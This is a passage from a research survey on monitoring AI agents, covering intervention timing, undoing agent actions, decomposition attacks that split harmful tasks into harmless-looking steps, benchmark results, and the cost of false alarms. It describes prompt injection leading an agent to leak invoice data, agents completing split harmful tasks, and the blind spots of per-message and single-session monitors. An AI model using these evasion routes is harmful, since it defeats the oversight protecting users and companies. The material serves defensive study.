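Live intervention clearly helped. The supervisors stepped in on almost all the failing runs, and interrupting a successful run did no measurable harm. They were better at noticing problems than at fixing them, since many runs still failed. A company that only wants the agent to stop and ask may care more about how well supervisors notice problems.

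Knowing how the run had ended helped surprisingly little, and only Sol did significantly better with that knowledge. When Sol supervised live, it tended to step in early and make the agent read something it had skipped, but the agent could still make the same mistake afterward. Canale and Soulis conclude that skill at explaining failures can be a poor predictor of skill at preventing them, though they found a clear gap in only one of four models.

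The two best supervisors also wrote the most at each checkpoint. At DeepSeek's rate, an agent would have to wait for its supervisor to write about 147,000 tokens over a run with 17 checkpoints and no intervention. The wait at each checkpoint may be acceptable before a refund, but it would be unreasonable before every file read.

These are small samples from one simulated business, and most of the failures came from a single small model. Canale and Soulis also chose failures that the agents made repeatedly, and failing runs made up 71% of the test, far more than in most real work. The failures were honest mistakes, so the results don't show how well a supervisor would handle prompt injections.

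### When a late alert is soon enough

An alert that comes after data has leaked can't undo the leak. In one failure, the long-running model published a result that it had been told to share only inside the company. OpenAI quickly closed the public submission, but other people had already read it and used the method, and six later record-setting entries cite it.

Somebody may be able to restore work that an agent has deleted or altered. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sets out three requirements for exact restoration: someone must have recorded the earlier state in full, whoever the agent acts for must be able to put it back without another person's help, and no outsider can have seen or acted on the change.

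The second and third requirements often fail. Waghmare and Sufi classified 536 tools that agents can use, and 203 of them do more than read. Only 31 of those 203 allow exact restoration, while 115 are in the least reversible class. Even 31 may be too high. Sufi reviewed a sample that included all 31, mostly by approving an AI system's suggested ratings, and only 2 tools in the whole sample were placed in the exact-restoration class. Part of the disagreement was about how to count outsiders who only notice a change, so the numbers are rough.

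Undoing an agent's changes also gets harder with time. In one experiment, someone edited a file after the agent had changed it, and restoring the saved copy erased that person's edit. A careful merge kept the later edit if it was in a different paragraph from the agent's change, but left overlapping edits for a person to sort out. In another experiment, deleting a database table that the agent had created also deleted a row that somebody had since added. Comparing the database with the old version would not have revealed the loss, because the two were identical. An alert within minutes is therefore much more useful than one the next day, even for reversible changes.

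Few agents are ready for this kind of repair. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with persistent memory, calls rollback the rarest capability among the systems it covers, and finds that undoing external effects such as payments is rarer still. *Parallax* (2026) proposes saving a copy of the state before every destructive action, so that a later alert or review can trigger a restoration. It recommends human approval for irreversible actions that affect the outside world, since restoring a saved copy can't undo them.

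Monitoring can prevent an irreversible action only if the first warning sign appears early enough for someone to respond. OpenAI's August targets allow 30 minutes for an alert after the system surfaces a concern, then another 30 minutes for responders to decide, so the agent could keep working for an hour. That would be fast enough to stop a break-in that gave more than a day's warning, but too slow to stop an agent from sending a customer list to the wrong address in its third action.

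Staged execution can give the reviewer time to judge the complete run before any of it affects other people. *Cordon* (2026) describes a system that makes local changes in a separate copy and holds outgoing actions, such as emails, in an outbox. When the agent has finished, the system checks the whole sequence, including where each result came from, and only then makes the changes permanent and releases the outbox. In the branch example, the deletion would still be pending when the reviewer compared it with the user's request.

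Staging turns the final review into a blocking check, but the agent waits once instead of hundreds of times. It works well for jobs whose outward effects can all wait until the end, such as preparing a set of invoices. An agent that needs a supplier's reply to continue can't hold its email until the end, so that email needs its own check before it goes out.

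## Harmful tasks split into harmless-looking steps

Holding an agent's changes until the end of a run lets a reviewer judge them together, but only if all the relevant steps happen in that run. A harmful task can also be spread over several requests or accounts, and each piece may pass every check.

Researchers use the term "decomposition" for splitting a harmful task into steps that look harmless. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) defines it as a series of requests that together achieve a harmful goal, although no single request does. A reviewer who reads only the latest message would put the probability that it serves the harmful goal close to zero, but one who also reads all the earlier messages would put it close to one. Improving a classifier that reads one message at a time won't solve this, because the missing information is in the other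 messages.

*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send the outside auditor "summary totals only". The agent copies raw invoice rows into a file called report.csv, and later asks to send the file to the auditor. No single step breaks the user's rule, because the agent is allowed to read the invoices and write files, and the auditor is an approved recipient, but together the steps would send the auditor raw invoice data.

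### Who divides the task, and who could notice

The user in this example was honest, and an instruction hidden in a supplier's note led the agent to copy the rows. In other cases, a malicious user splits the task on purpose. This difference determines which reviewer could see every step.

| Who divides the task | Task intake | Plan review | Each action | Whole run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A user, within one conversation | Has only the first request | Has only the plan for the current request | Has the pieces if the reviewer reads earlier requests and actions | Has all the pieces |
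| The agent, while working on an honest request | Has only the honest request | Has the pieces if the plan lists the steps that combine | Has the pieces if the reviewer knows where files and data came from | Has all the pieces |
| A lead agent, among several sub-agents | Has only the original request | Has the pieces if the lead agent writes down how it will divide the work | Has one sub-agent's piece, unless the reviewer reads the lead agent's run | Has all the pieces in the lead agent's run, but not in any one sub-agent's |
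| A user, across sessions or accounts | Has the pieces only with records of earlier tasks and of who sent them | Has one piece | Has one piece | Has one piece, unless the monitor links sessions |

When a user splits a harmful task across messages in one conversation, classifiers that judge each message alone can detect little, even though the full conversation contains every step. An agent can produce the same pattern without a malicious user, as did the long-running model that OpenAI temporarily paused. *HINTBench* (2026) tests for such failures using runs in which the instructions are harmless and nobody is attacking the agent. A reviewer must decide whether each finished run was unsafe and identify the steps that made it so.

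Sub-agents can make harm harder to detect because each may receive only part of the task. *The Blind Spot of Agent Safety* (2026), which tests computer-use agents with ordinary-looking instructions, reports that safety got worse when a multi-agent system divided the work. Pramod and colleagues recommend monitoring the lead agent's run because it contains every instruction the lead agent sent.

Attackers have already split harmful tasks across sessions. *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (Brown, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026) describes a spying campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025. The attackers used Claude Code against about thirty targets by giving it small tasks that looked innocent. Anthropic identified the campaign by combining evidence from separate sessions.

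### How agents did on DecompBench

*Hidden in Plain Sight* (Kothamasu, Smith and Yadav, 2026) introduces DecompBench, a benchmark that measures how much protection agents lose when a task arrives in parts. It has 253 harmful tasks in eight categories, including data theft, financial crime and tampering with audit records. The tasks take place in a simulated company with a database, a code repository, file storage and a chat service. The researchers began with 101 handwritten outlines in which each step depends on others, so no single step could complete the task. A language model then divided each task into three to nine parts, six on average.

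The results would mean little if the parts were openly harmful, so the researchers gave each part to three guard models without the original task or the neighbouring parts. Guard models are classifiers trained to recognise harmful text. On average, they labelled between 96.5% and 97.3% of the parts harmless. The researchers compared 150 of these labels with human judgement and found 95% to 99% agreement.

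That result is good for single parts, but a task has about six. If 3% of parts look harmful and they are spread randomly across tasks, about 17% of tasks contain at least one (1 − 0.97⁶ ≈ 0.17). Those tasks don't strictly fit the definition of decomposition, and a reviewer who judged each part alone could in principle stop them.

Seven agents attempted every task whole and then in parts. The researchers cleared the conversation after each part, so the agent's only link to its earlier work was the state of the company's systems.

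| | Refused, whole task | Refused at least one part | Fully completed, whole task | Fully completed, in parts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six agents, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 | 88.3–96.4% | 5.5–16.6% | At most 2.8% | 42.7–68.3% |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 23.8% | 1.8% | 15.7% | 32.0% |

The six agents' refusal rates on divided tasks are no higher than the rough 17% estimate above, so the agents may mostly have refused tasks with a part that was recognizably harmful on its own. When agents didn't complete a divided task, the cause was usually incompetence, as between 68% and 97% of those failures involved no refusal. More capable agents might therefore complete more of these tasks, though GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 completed fewer than the smaller models GPT-5-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5. Kothamasu and colleagues attribute this to overthinking.

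The study tested whether the agents themselves would refuse, but it did not test any dedicated defence. Its harmlessness check suggests that a guard judging one part at a time would miss most of them, since the three guards would have let about 97% of the parts through. A monitor that saw only one conversation would have had the same problem. But every part acted on the same company's systems, so the company's logs would have contained the whole sequence.

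### The harm window

Research on catching split tasks largely began in 2025, when Chen, Joshi and colleagues proposed sequential monitors. A sequential monitor rereads the conversation after each new message and judges whether the requests so far add up to something harmful. To test this, they built DecomposedHarm, a set of harmful agent tasks that they divided into parts and had people check. They counted an alarm as a success if it came at or before the request that made the harmful goal achievable, even if it came on the first message.

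Pramod and colleagues reused these tasks in October 2026 but asked whether the alarm came at a useful moment. They define a *harm window* for each harmful run. It opens with the first message in which the agent commits to doing anything harmful, and closes with the tool call that carries out the overall goal. In one 72-message run, a user gets an agent to collect a company's passwords by email. The agent commits to sending the deceptive email at message 25 and sends the stolen passwords away at message 68. An alarm at message 1, when the agent has only offered to look up the company's staff portal, is too early. An alarm at message 71 is too late. (*PASTABench* scores monitors against a similar "optimal intervention window" on its 1,139 samples.)

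The benchmark has about 6,200 transcripts. They include 1,165 split tasks (half of them harmless), 582 harder versions with unrelated requests mixed in, 1,644 runs in which the agent refuses partway through, and 2,828 runs containing a prompt injection. Of the 17 monitor configurations, 14 are prompts for general-purpose models and three use existing guard models. The prompted monitors give messages a suspicion score from 1 to 10 and raise an alarm if it exceeds a threshold.

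The table shows four of the prompted monitors, all running on the open model Gemma 4. Each was allowed to raise an alarm on at most 10% of harmless runs.

| What the monitor reads and judges | Split tasks: harmful runs flagged | Split tasks: first alarm inside the window | Injections: harmful runs flagged | Injections: first alarm inside the window |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's latest message; judges the action | 78.4% | 33.4% | 81.5% | 62.4% |
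| Everything so far; judges what the requests add up to | 95.6% | 16.6% | No usable threshold | – |
| Everything so far; judges the agent's latest action | 94.3% | 43.3% | 99.7% | 94.9% |
| Passages that one model quotes from the run; a second model scores them | 93.2% | 49.5% | 99.5% | 90.0% |

The second and third monitors read the same text, but one judges its content and the other judges the agent's action. They separate harmful from harmless split tasks almost equally well, with AUCs of 0.960 and 0.952. The AUC is the chance that a monitor scores a randomly chosen harmful run above a randomly chosen harmless one. On prompt injections, the action monitor's AUC was 0.985, while the content monitor's was 0.521, barely better than chance. Even at its strictest threshold, the content monitor flagged 63% of the harmless runs.

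This is probably because the harmless injection runs also contain the attacker's text, which the agent reads but doesn't follow as it finishes the user's task. A monitor looking for malicious content finds it in both harmful and harmless runs, and only the agent's behaviour distinguishes them. The benchmark's design makes this contrast sharper, but real agents also encounter malicious text that they ignore.

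### Alarms at the wrong time

A monitor can have a high AUC and still raise its alarms at the wrong time, because the AUC uses the highest score anywhere in the run. For example, a monitor that flags the first message of every harmful run and never flags a harmless run has an AUC of 1, although none of its alarms falls inside the window. A monitor that instead flags only the last message of each harmful run also has an AUC of 1, but its alarms come too late to prevent anything.

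In this benchmark, nearly all the badly timed alarms on split tasks were early. Chen, Joshi and colleagues would count these as successes, and stopping the agent early does prevent the harm if the user is malicious. Pramod and colleagues give them no credit, because an alarm raised before the agent has done anything harmful disrupts its work and is hard to act on. When they examined 21 early alarms, many were on preparatory steps, though only one came before any harmful content had appeared. Counting alarms up to four messages early as timely raised the share of timely alarms by 14 to 27 percentage points for the five monitors they report. An early alarm therefore seems a reasonable basis for a closer look, but a poor one for closing someone's account.

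The refusal transcripts suggest that monitors often react to the request rather than to what the agent does. When the agent refused at what would have been its first harmful step, monitors that judged actions still flagged 28% to 48% of the runs with most models. The content monitor scored the refusals themselves at least 8 out of 10 with every model but the smallest. These alarms might help a company find malicious users, but they are false alarms if the purpose is to stop an agent from doing harm.

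The timing figures are rough. A language model decided where each split task's window opened, and when a second model independently labelled 40 runs, it chose exactly the same message in 67.5% of them. The researchers also chose the thresholds using the test data. Setting them beforehand lowered the share of timely alarms on split tasks by about 12 percentage points on average. Gemma 4 wrote all the agents' messages and simulated the tools, so real runs may look different.

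### Giving the monitor more history

The simplest defence is to let the monitor read more of the run. Two monitors in the table judge the agent's latest action, but one reads only the latest message and the other also reads everything before it. On split tasks, the extra history raised the share of harmful runs flagged from 78.4% to 94.3%, and the share flagged inside the window from 33.4% to 43.3%. Sequential monitors kept an AUC of at least 0.90 on split tasks even with a model of only 2 billion parameters.

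But a monitor also has to find the relevant parts of a long history. The best timing came from the pair of models in which one picks out passages for the other to score. Brown and colleagues found that their monitor flagged more harmful requests as a conversation grew to several thousand tokens, but further growth didn't help. Research on untrusted models had a similar result, with monitors that track suspicious build-up doing better than those that merely receive more history. If a monitor rereads the whole run at every message, the total text it reads also grows roughly with the square of the run's length.

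### Telling the approver what the next action would complete

Hossain and colleagues (November 2026) tried to connect the steps for the reviewer. Their system records the agent's tool calls and ignores the agent's account of them. Whenever the agent writes a file, the system marks the file as derived from everything that went into it. This is deliberately cautious, since the agent may not have copied anything sensitive from a given source. Before an action with outside consequences, the system works out the combined effect of the steps, compares it with the user's original rule and returns "allowed", "violation" or "unknown".

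In the invoice example, the approval screen shows the user's rule, the exact file and recipient, and a statement that the attachment came from raw invoice rows and would go to the auditor. The statement links to the recorded steps behind it, and the approver decides whether the action breaks the rule.

Eighty volunteers each used one of four screens to make 12 approval decisions, half of them on harmful requests. The log and the consequence screen contained the same facts.

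| What the approver saw | Harmful requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| Those details, the user's rule and a full log in time order | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| The same facts arranged around the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

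Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. Stating the consequence may have helped further. The adjusted reduction compared with the log was 7.9 percentage points, but the 95% interval ran from a 19.7-point reduction to a 3.8-point increase. When the violation depended on several steps, people approved 7 of 30 harmful requests with either screen. This is disappointing because a summary should help most in those cases. The researchers suggest that one sentence may be too short to explain a long chain.

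The same records were much more effective when software acted on them directly. Without blocking, two agents carried out forbidden actions in 52 and 58 of 120 malicious runs. When the system blocked every "violation" and "unknown", those numbers fell to 6 and 7, and each agent completed only 4 fewer of its 120 legitimate runs. A check typically took 24 milliseconds and required no additional model calls.

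The full system caught 69 of the 80 violations that depended on earlier steps, but only 16 without its record of the accumulated state. This is strong evidence that a check before each action can handle split tasks if it tracks what the agent has already done.

The system requires complete, trustworthy records and a rule stated by the user. When some records were missing, it caught 51 of the 80, and blocking every "unknown" reduced the share of legitimate runs completed to 76.7%. The tests repeated 24 pairs of scenarios many times, so performance on unfamiliar workflows could be worse.

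### Keeping a running record of suspicion

A monitor can also add up weak signs of trouble without a rule from the user. *THRD* (2026) does this within one conversation. After the model replies, an evaluator judges whether the reply could help someone do harm, and that judgement counts towards the decision on the next message. Several replies in a row that would each help slightly with harm might justify blocking the user, even though one wouldn't.

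Averaging risk scores across messages can hide a high-risk message in a long harmless stretch. If nine messages score 1 for risk and one scores 9, the average is only 1.8. *Cognitive Firewall* (2026) cites an analysis showing that this kind of average is inherently insufficient, and uses several separate checks instead.

Brown and colleagues keep their record across accounts. An ordinary monitor first scores each request separately. The system then groups the request with similar ones from other users and stores suspicious requests. If a group accumulates enough moderately suspicious requests, or a single request scores high enough, a language model reads the related conversations together and decides whether to refuse. Most requests don't reach this last stage, so the delay is negligible for about 99% of traffic.

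The researchers hid cyberattacks, split into steps, among harmless conversations and compared their system with an ordinary monitor that used the same model. With ten harmless conversations for every harmful one, their system caught between 81% and 87% of the attacks while refusing something in 2.4% to 3.1% of harmless conversations. The ordinary monitor caught 75% at a similar false positive rate. With a hundred harmless conversations for every harmful one, and 1.47% of harmless conversations affected, their system caught 65.8% of the attacks and the ordinary monitor caught 55%. Their system also caught attacks about 30% earlier.

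An attack counts as caught if the monitor refuses any one of its requests, so some of the harm may already have happened by then. The advantage shrank as harmless traffic grew, and a large public service probably has far more than a hundred harmless conversations for each harmful one. A long memory can also cause false alarms. In an early version, ambiguous requests stayed in the record too long and made later ones look suspicious, so the researchers began removing duplicates and showing the final reviewer only the most suspicious entries.

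None of these studies tested the three defences on the same tasks, so their detection rates can't be ranked. Tracking where files came from works well when a company controls the agent's tools and the user has set a clear limit, while a record of suspicion is more useful to a provider that doesn't know what its users are trying to do.

### What a single session cannot show

The limit on checks confined to one session is partly mathematical. Xu (2026), in *The Oversight Gap*, considers a monitor that reads one run and either approves or blocks it. Let P₀ be the distribution of acceptable runs and P₁ the distribution of violating ones. The monitor's balanced accuracy is the average of two shares, the acceptable runs it approves and the violating runs it blocks. If *A* is the set of runs it approves, its balanced accuracy is ½ + ½[P₀(*A*) − P₁(*A*)]. The difference in brackets can't exceed the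 total variation distance between the distributions, written TV, which is 0 when the two kinds of run look identical and 1 when they never overlap. So for any monitor, however capable:

balanced accuracy ≤ ½ + ½ TV(P₀, P₁)

With a TV of 0.2, the best possible monitor gets 60%. With a TV of 0, it can only guess.

Xu tested whether nine language models could tell when an assistant had revealed another customer's data. If the assistant states a plausible address, nothing in the conversation shows whose address it is. When conversations with and without a leak were identical, the models did no better than chance, which is the best any monitor can do. But they also averaged only 60.9% when the leaked value was obviously of the wrong type, such as a blood group given as an address, although a 20-line program scored 100%. Telling the models what to check recovered 61% of the shortfall. Today's monitors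 therefore miss a good deal of evidence that is in the conversation.

The bound also applies to split tasks. If a session containing one part looks just like an honest user's session, no monitor that sees only that session can tell the two apart. In practice, the parts often contain some sign of the attack. The ordinary monitor in Brown and colleagues' test judged each context separately and still caught more than half the attacks, though it had many chances to catch each one because a single refusal was enough.

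A provider can get around the limit by connecting related sessions, but it has to find them first. *Cross-Session Decomposition Attacks* (Liao, Wang et al., 2026) compares this to someone planning a robot who asks separately about battery chemistry, motor torque and sensor calibration. The questions share a purpose but few words, so an ordinary search for similar text may not connect them. The researchers trained a small model of 22 million parameters to retrieve past requests with the same underlying purpose, which a guard model then judges together. The small model found related requests better than much larger general-purpose search models. For this to work, the provider has to store and search its users' conversations, which is a real loss of privacy.

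Some sessions can't be connected. *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* (Sun, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) proves that when a service can't link accounts, its request history doesn't reveal who combines the answers. The paper suggests reliable identity checks, narrower authorisation and restricted tools. These are mostly decisions for task intake, even though intake screening is poor at recognising a split task from its first request. A company running agents for its own staff has an advantage over a public service because it already knows its users and can keep records on the systems the agents change.

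## False alarms, missed harms and the price of each check

The defences against split tasks mostly work by judging more actions and reading more history each time. This takes more compute, and each extra verdict could stop an agent that was doing nothing wrong. A check is worth having only if the harm it prevents outweighs the added compute and false alarms.

### From one check to a whole run

Suppose a check wrongly stops a harmless action with probability *f*, and so lets it through with probability 1 − *f*. If the check's errors are independent, it lets all *n* actions of a harmless run through with probability (1 − *f*)ⁿ. The chance of at least one false alarm is therefore

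1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ

*Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (2026) defines false alarm risk in the same way, counting a safe sequence as a false alarm if the monitor raises an alarm at any step. The table uses *f* = 0.4%, the rate Anthropic reported for auto mode in March 2026.

| Actions checked | Chance of at least one false alarm | Average number of false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4% | 0.004 |
| 50 | 18% | 0.2 |
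| 200 | 55% | 0.8 |
| 500 | 87% | 2 |

Only the actions that reach the check count towards *n*. In the snapshot of Codex that Trębacz and colleagues published, 720 of 10,000 actions went to the reviewer. At that rate, a run of 200 actions would need about 14 reviews, and the chance of a false alarm would be about 5.5% with the same *f*. Exempting some kinds of action from review is probably the easiest way to cut false alarms, as long as those actions really are harmless.

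It also helps to match each kind of action to a suitable check. With its classifier switched on for every type of action, the system in *Parallax* blocked 18 of 50 legitimate actions. Fourteen of those blocks occurred because the classifier was trained on the text of prompt injections and misclassified ordinary file writes, deletions, emails and web requests as attacks. By default, the system sends such actions to an evaluator that considers context, and in that configuration it blocked none of the 50. This is a clear improvement, but the result is still compatible with a true rate of about 6%, or 12 false alarms in 200 checks.

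In practice, errors aren't independent. Raghav (2026), in *Pre-Crime for Agents, at the Last Second*, trained a probe on an agent's internal activations to predict when the agent was about to reveal a secret. The agent's operator had told it to keep the secret, and a second agent kept asking for it. Raghav set the probe to flag 5% of ordinary calls to the model. Runs in which the agent never revealed the secret typically had 23 calls to score, so if errors were independent, about 69% of these runs would have had at least one flag. In fact, 59% did, because the flags clustered in the same runs.

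False alarms probably cluster because whatever triggers one tends to persist. If a project's deployment script looks dangerous, the check may flag it every time the agent uses it. Outages can also cause repeated denials in Claude Code, which denies an action when the server returns no verdict.

Misses are also more common in some kinds of task than others. *Learning Efficient Guardrails for Compliance* (2025) reports that 90% of 1,091 errors by a guard model that checks agents' actions against written policies were misses. The error rate was higher in runs of more than nine steps. Most errors came from shopping, Reddit and GitLab tasks, and few came from map tasks. An agent that does long tasks on one of the harder sites may therefore get much less protection than the guard's average performance suggests.

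Clustering leaves the average number of false alarms unchanged but concentrates them in fewer runs. If errors were independent and occurred in 0.4% of checks, three false blocks in a row would happen in about one of every 80,000 runs of 200 checks. So when a harmless run reaches auto mode's limit of three consecutive blocks, the classifier has almost certainly repeated the same error. It makes sense to ask the user then, because another retry would probably fail for the same reason.

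### Making each alarm cheaper

At a false-alarm rate of 0.4% per check, a harmless run of 200 checks has a 55% chance of at least one false alarm. That would be unacceptable if every alarm ended the run, but in auto mode an alarm usually leads to one retry, so such a run needs less than one retry on average. According to Anthropic, about 10% of sessions at the payroll company Gusto include a denial. Some of those denials are presumably correct, and Gusto still runs auto mode as its default.

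A check can be more sensitive when its false alarms cause little disruption. When flagged calls were only sent for review, Raghav's probe could flag 5.5% of the calls in harmless runs, and it caught 82% of the leaking calls. Stopping the agent is much more disruptive, so Raghav also tried a threshold strict enough to halt only about one harmless run in twenty. At that threshold, the probe caught 26% of the runs that leaked.

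The strict threshold was also hard to set. Raghav chose it using the test runs, to show the trade-off. A threshold chosen on the probe's training runs halted 29% of harmless test runs, almost six times the target. A developer who wants a check to stop agents outright should probably set its threshold on fresh, ordinary runs.

### How many alarms are real

Let *p* be the share of actions that are harmful and *r* the share of harmful actions that the check catches. The share of alarms that are real is

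*pr* / [*pr* + (1 − *p*)*f*]

Suppose 1 action in 1,000 is harmful, and the check matches auto mode's March rates, catching 83% of harmful actions and wrongly stopping 0.4% of harmless ones. In a million actions, it would stop 830 of the 1,000 harmful ones and 3,996 of the 999,000 harmless ones, so about 17% of its 4,826 alarms would be real. That share would be 68% if 1 action in 100 were harmful, and 2% if 1 in 10,000 were.

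In the snapshot from Trębacz and colleagues, the reviewer denied 7 of 10,000 actions. If all seven denials were correct and the reviewer caught 90% of harmful actions, about 8 in 10,000 were harmful, which suggests that 1 in 1,000 is a reasonable guess. The true rate may be lower because some denials were probably mistakes, or higher because the reviewer never saw what happened inside the sandbox.

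Benchmarks contain far more harm than real use does, which makes detectors' alarms look more trustworthy. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) tested detectors on 165 runs, of which 144 had failed, so 97% to 99% of alarms were correct. The paper also calculates accuracy at more realistic failure rates. A detector that catches 63% of failures and wrongly flags 10% of successful runs would be right in 25% of its alarms if 5% of runs failed, and in 6% if 1% failed.

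*Positive-Unlabeled Learning for Agent Safety False Alarm Auditing* (Yan, Gao and colleagues, 2026) found that, even on benchmark data, 39.4% to 57.9% of alarms from agent safety monitors were on safe runs. The monitors gave false and genuine alarms similar scores, so a stricter threshold would have removed genuine alarms too.

Yan and colleagues instead trained a model to put the alarms most likely to be false at the front of the review queue. It averaged 0.64 on a standard measure of ranking quality. A random order would score about the share of alarms that are false, which was 0.39 to 0.58 here, so the model's gain was modest.

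Whether 17% is good enough depends on what happens after an alarm. If the agent just retries, the check causes about five unnecessary retries for each harmful action it stops, which is well worth it. If every alarm goes to a person, that person will find nothing wrong five times out of six and may start to dismiss alarms without reading them.

### A second stage that clears alarms

Out of 10,000 harmless actions, auto mode's first stage flags 850, and its second stage clears 810 of those and blocks 40.

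The second stage also clears some harmful actions. At Anthropic's rates for real overeager actions, the first stage would flag 934 out of 1,000, and the second would wrongly clear 104 of those, leaving 830 blocked. The 104 is very uncertain because the rates come from only 52 real cases, of which the second stage wrongly cleared about five.

If 1 action in 1,000 is harmful, the second stage prevents about 810 false alarms in every 10,000 actions and lets through about one more harmful action. This is worthwhile unless that harmful action would do more damage than about 780 false alarms. An ordinary shell command probably wouldn't, but deleting a production database easily could, so a developer might reasonably let the first stage, which flags more actions, decide such cases alone, or send them to a person.

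A second stage helps only if it is more accurate than the first or uses different information. Raghav paired the probe with a text check on the same input and halted a run only when both flagged it. With the same limit on how many harmless runs could be halted, the best pairing caught 9 of 38 leaking runs, while the probe alone caught 10. Raghav concludes that flagged calls should go to a reviewer with different information, such as a person or a check that reads the drafted reply.

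### When every check must approve

Auto mode blocks an action only if both stages flag it. Many other systems block an action if any check flags it. If the checks' errors are independent, their miss rates multiply, so two checks that each miss 17% of harmful actions would together miss 2.9%, and three would miss 0.5%. False alarm rates roughly add, so three checks that each block 0.4% of harmless actions would together block about 1.2%.

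The multiplication fails if the checks tend to miss the same things. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, give the exact formula for two checks on the same input. If their miss rates are *m*₁ and *m*₂, and *ρ* is the correlation between their misses, the chance that both miss is

*m*₁*m*₂ + *ρ*√[*m*₁(1 − *m*₁)*m*₂(1 − *m*₂)]

The table applies this to two checks with auto mode's March error rates, assuming that false alarms have the same correlation as misses.

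| Correlation between errors | Harmful actions that both miss | Harmless actions that at least one stops |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.9% | 0.80% |
| 0.39 | 8.4% | 0.64% |
| 1 | 17% | 0.40% |

The middle row uses a value measured in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026). Kohli had nine models from seven families judge whether one sentence follows from another, and compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.39. All nine models were wrong on the same 51 of 1,000 items, while fewer than one such item would be expected if their errors were independent.

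Kohli converts this correlation into an effective number of independent judges. For *k* judges with average correlation *φ*, this number is *k* / [1 + (*k* − 1)*φ*], which gives 2.18 for the nine models. Adding more similar models can't raise it above 1/*φ*, or about 2.6. The panel did not perform meaningfully better than its best member.

Other studies also found that models share errors. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), ten open-weight judges were equivalent to 3.51 independent ones, and changing the model family, prompt style or training seed didn't remove the shared errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors were more correlated between models from the same developer and between more accurate models. If that trend continues, better monitors will each miss fewer harms, but adding a second one will help less than its accuracy alone suggests.

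These models were judging or answering questions about text, so the exact numbers may not hold for agent monitors. *Correlated Failures of AI Approval Monitors* (Zanolini, 2026) provides the closest evidence on monitors. It tested twelve monitors on payments under attack, pairing each of four small models with each of three records. Monitors that read the same record tended to fail together, while sharing a model family predicted almost nothing about joint failures. Requiring approvals from monitors that covered at least two different records was as safe as the best voting rule and blocked fewer correct payments. Adding a simple program that compares the payment's details with the company's records made the group more robust, because persuasive text doesn't affect it.

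A second check should therefore use different evidence or a different method. Another language model reading the same transcript is probably a poor choice, even if the model comes from another company.

Combining checks can also produce more false alarms than their individual rates would lead a developer to expect. Alotaibi and Ahmed stacked seven safeguards around a chat model and predicted from separate tests that the stack would refuse 60% of harmless prompts, but it refused 83%. The layers ran in sequence, and some of them changed the prompt that the next layer received, so testing each layer alone couldn't measure the effect. A developer who combines checks needs to test the whole combination on ordinary work.

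### When a check pays for itself

Let *L* be the loss that a check avoids when it catches a harmful action, *c* the cost of running the check once, and *D* the cost of a false alarm. The check prevents an average loss of *prL* per action. It always costs *c*, and it also costs *D* whenever it stops a harmless action, so it pays when

*prL* > *c* + (1 − *p*)*fD*

For a check that reports after the action, *L* includes only what somebody can still restore.

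Comparing a low-harm action with a high-harm one shows how the rule works. Anthropic graded the harm in real sessions from 0 to 10, with overwriting a scratch file as an example of 0 and deleting rows from a production database as an example of 7. Reading a file usually belongs near the bottom of that scale. The probabilities and dollar amounts in the table are invented, but the check's rates of 83% and 0.4% are auto mode's from March.

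| | Reading a file | Deleting production data |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of harm, *p* | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 100 |
| Loss avoided, *L* | $50 | $20,000 |
| Cost of checking, *c* | $0.002 | $0.002 |
| Cost of a false alarm, *D* | $0.50 | $50 |
| Average loss prevented | $0.0004 | $166 |
| Average cost | $0.004 | $0.20 |

Checking the file read costs about ten times what it saves. The loss from an unchecked read is small because reading a file changes nothing, and a later check can still stop the agent from sending the contents out. Without that later check, a confidential file could justify checking the read. With these numbers, the check breaks even at a loss of about $480.

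For the deletion, the check saves about 800 times what it costs, so even large errors in the estimates would not change the conclusion. Ji and colleagues report the worst published error rates for auto mode. Their deliberately vague requests led the classifier to miss 70% of the harmful actions it reviewed and block 32% of the harmless ones. Even at those rates, the check would prevent about $59 of loss per deletion and cost about $16.

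The rule also shows when to add a second check. After the classifier has approved a deletion, the chance that it is harmful has fallen from 1% to about 0.17%, so the expected loss is about $34. A ten-minute review by an engineer at $100 an hour costs about $17, so it is worth adding only if the engineer would catch at least half of the harmful deletions that the classifier missed.

An intake check makes one decision for the whole task, so a much higher error rate is tolerable. The permission classifier that Noyan recommends denied something necessary in 21% of tasks. If the user can fix each case in a minute, the average delay is about 13 seconds per task. If the agent is working overnight with nobody to ask, the same error may waste the whole night's work, and *D* is far larger.

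### Compute, tokens and waiting time

OpenAI estimated that its August monitoring system uses compute equal to 20% of the inference compute (the computing needed to run a model) that it monitors, not of all the company's compute. The figure varies a lot between workloads. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* notes that OpenAI didn't say what share of its total compute it monitors. If the share were a quarter, monitoring would add 5% to the total. A spokesperson said that OpenAI won't pass the cost on to customers.

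If monitoring adds 20% to compute costs, it costs $2 for a run that uses $10 of compute. If 1 run in 1,000 is seriously harmful and the monitor catches 80% of those in time, monitoring is worth the money when each catch avoids more than $2,500 in losses on average, ignoring false alarms. That threshold seems low for agents with access to a company's systems, but high for agents that summarise documents in a sandbox.

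The weapons classifier that Cunningham and colleagues built for Claude adds only about 1% overhead. Its overhead is probably lower than OpenAI's because it checks exchanges of text, while OpenAI's later stages investigate whole sequences of activity. OpenAI doesn't break down its figure.

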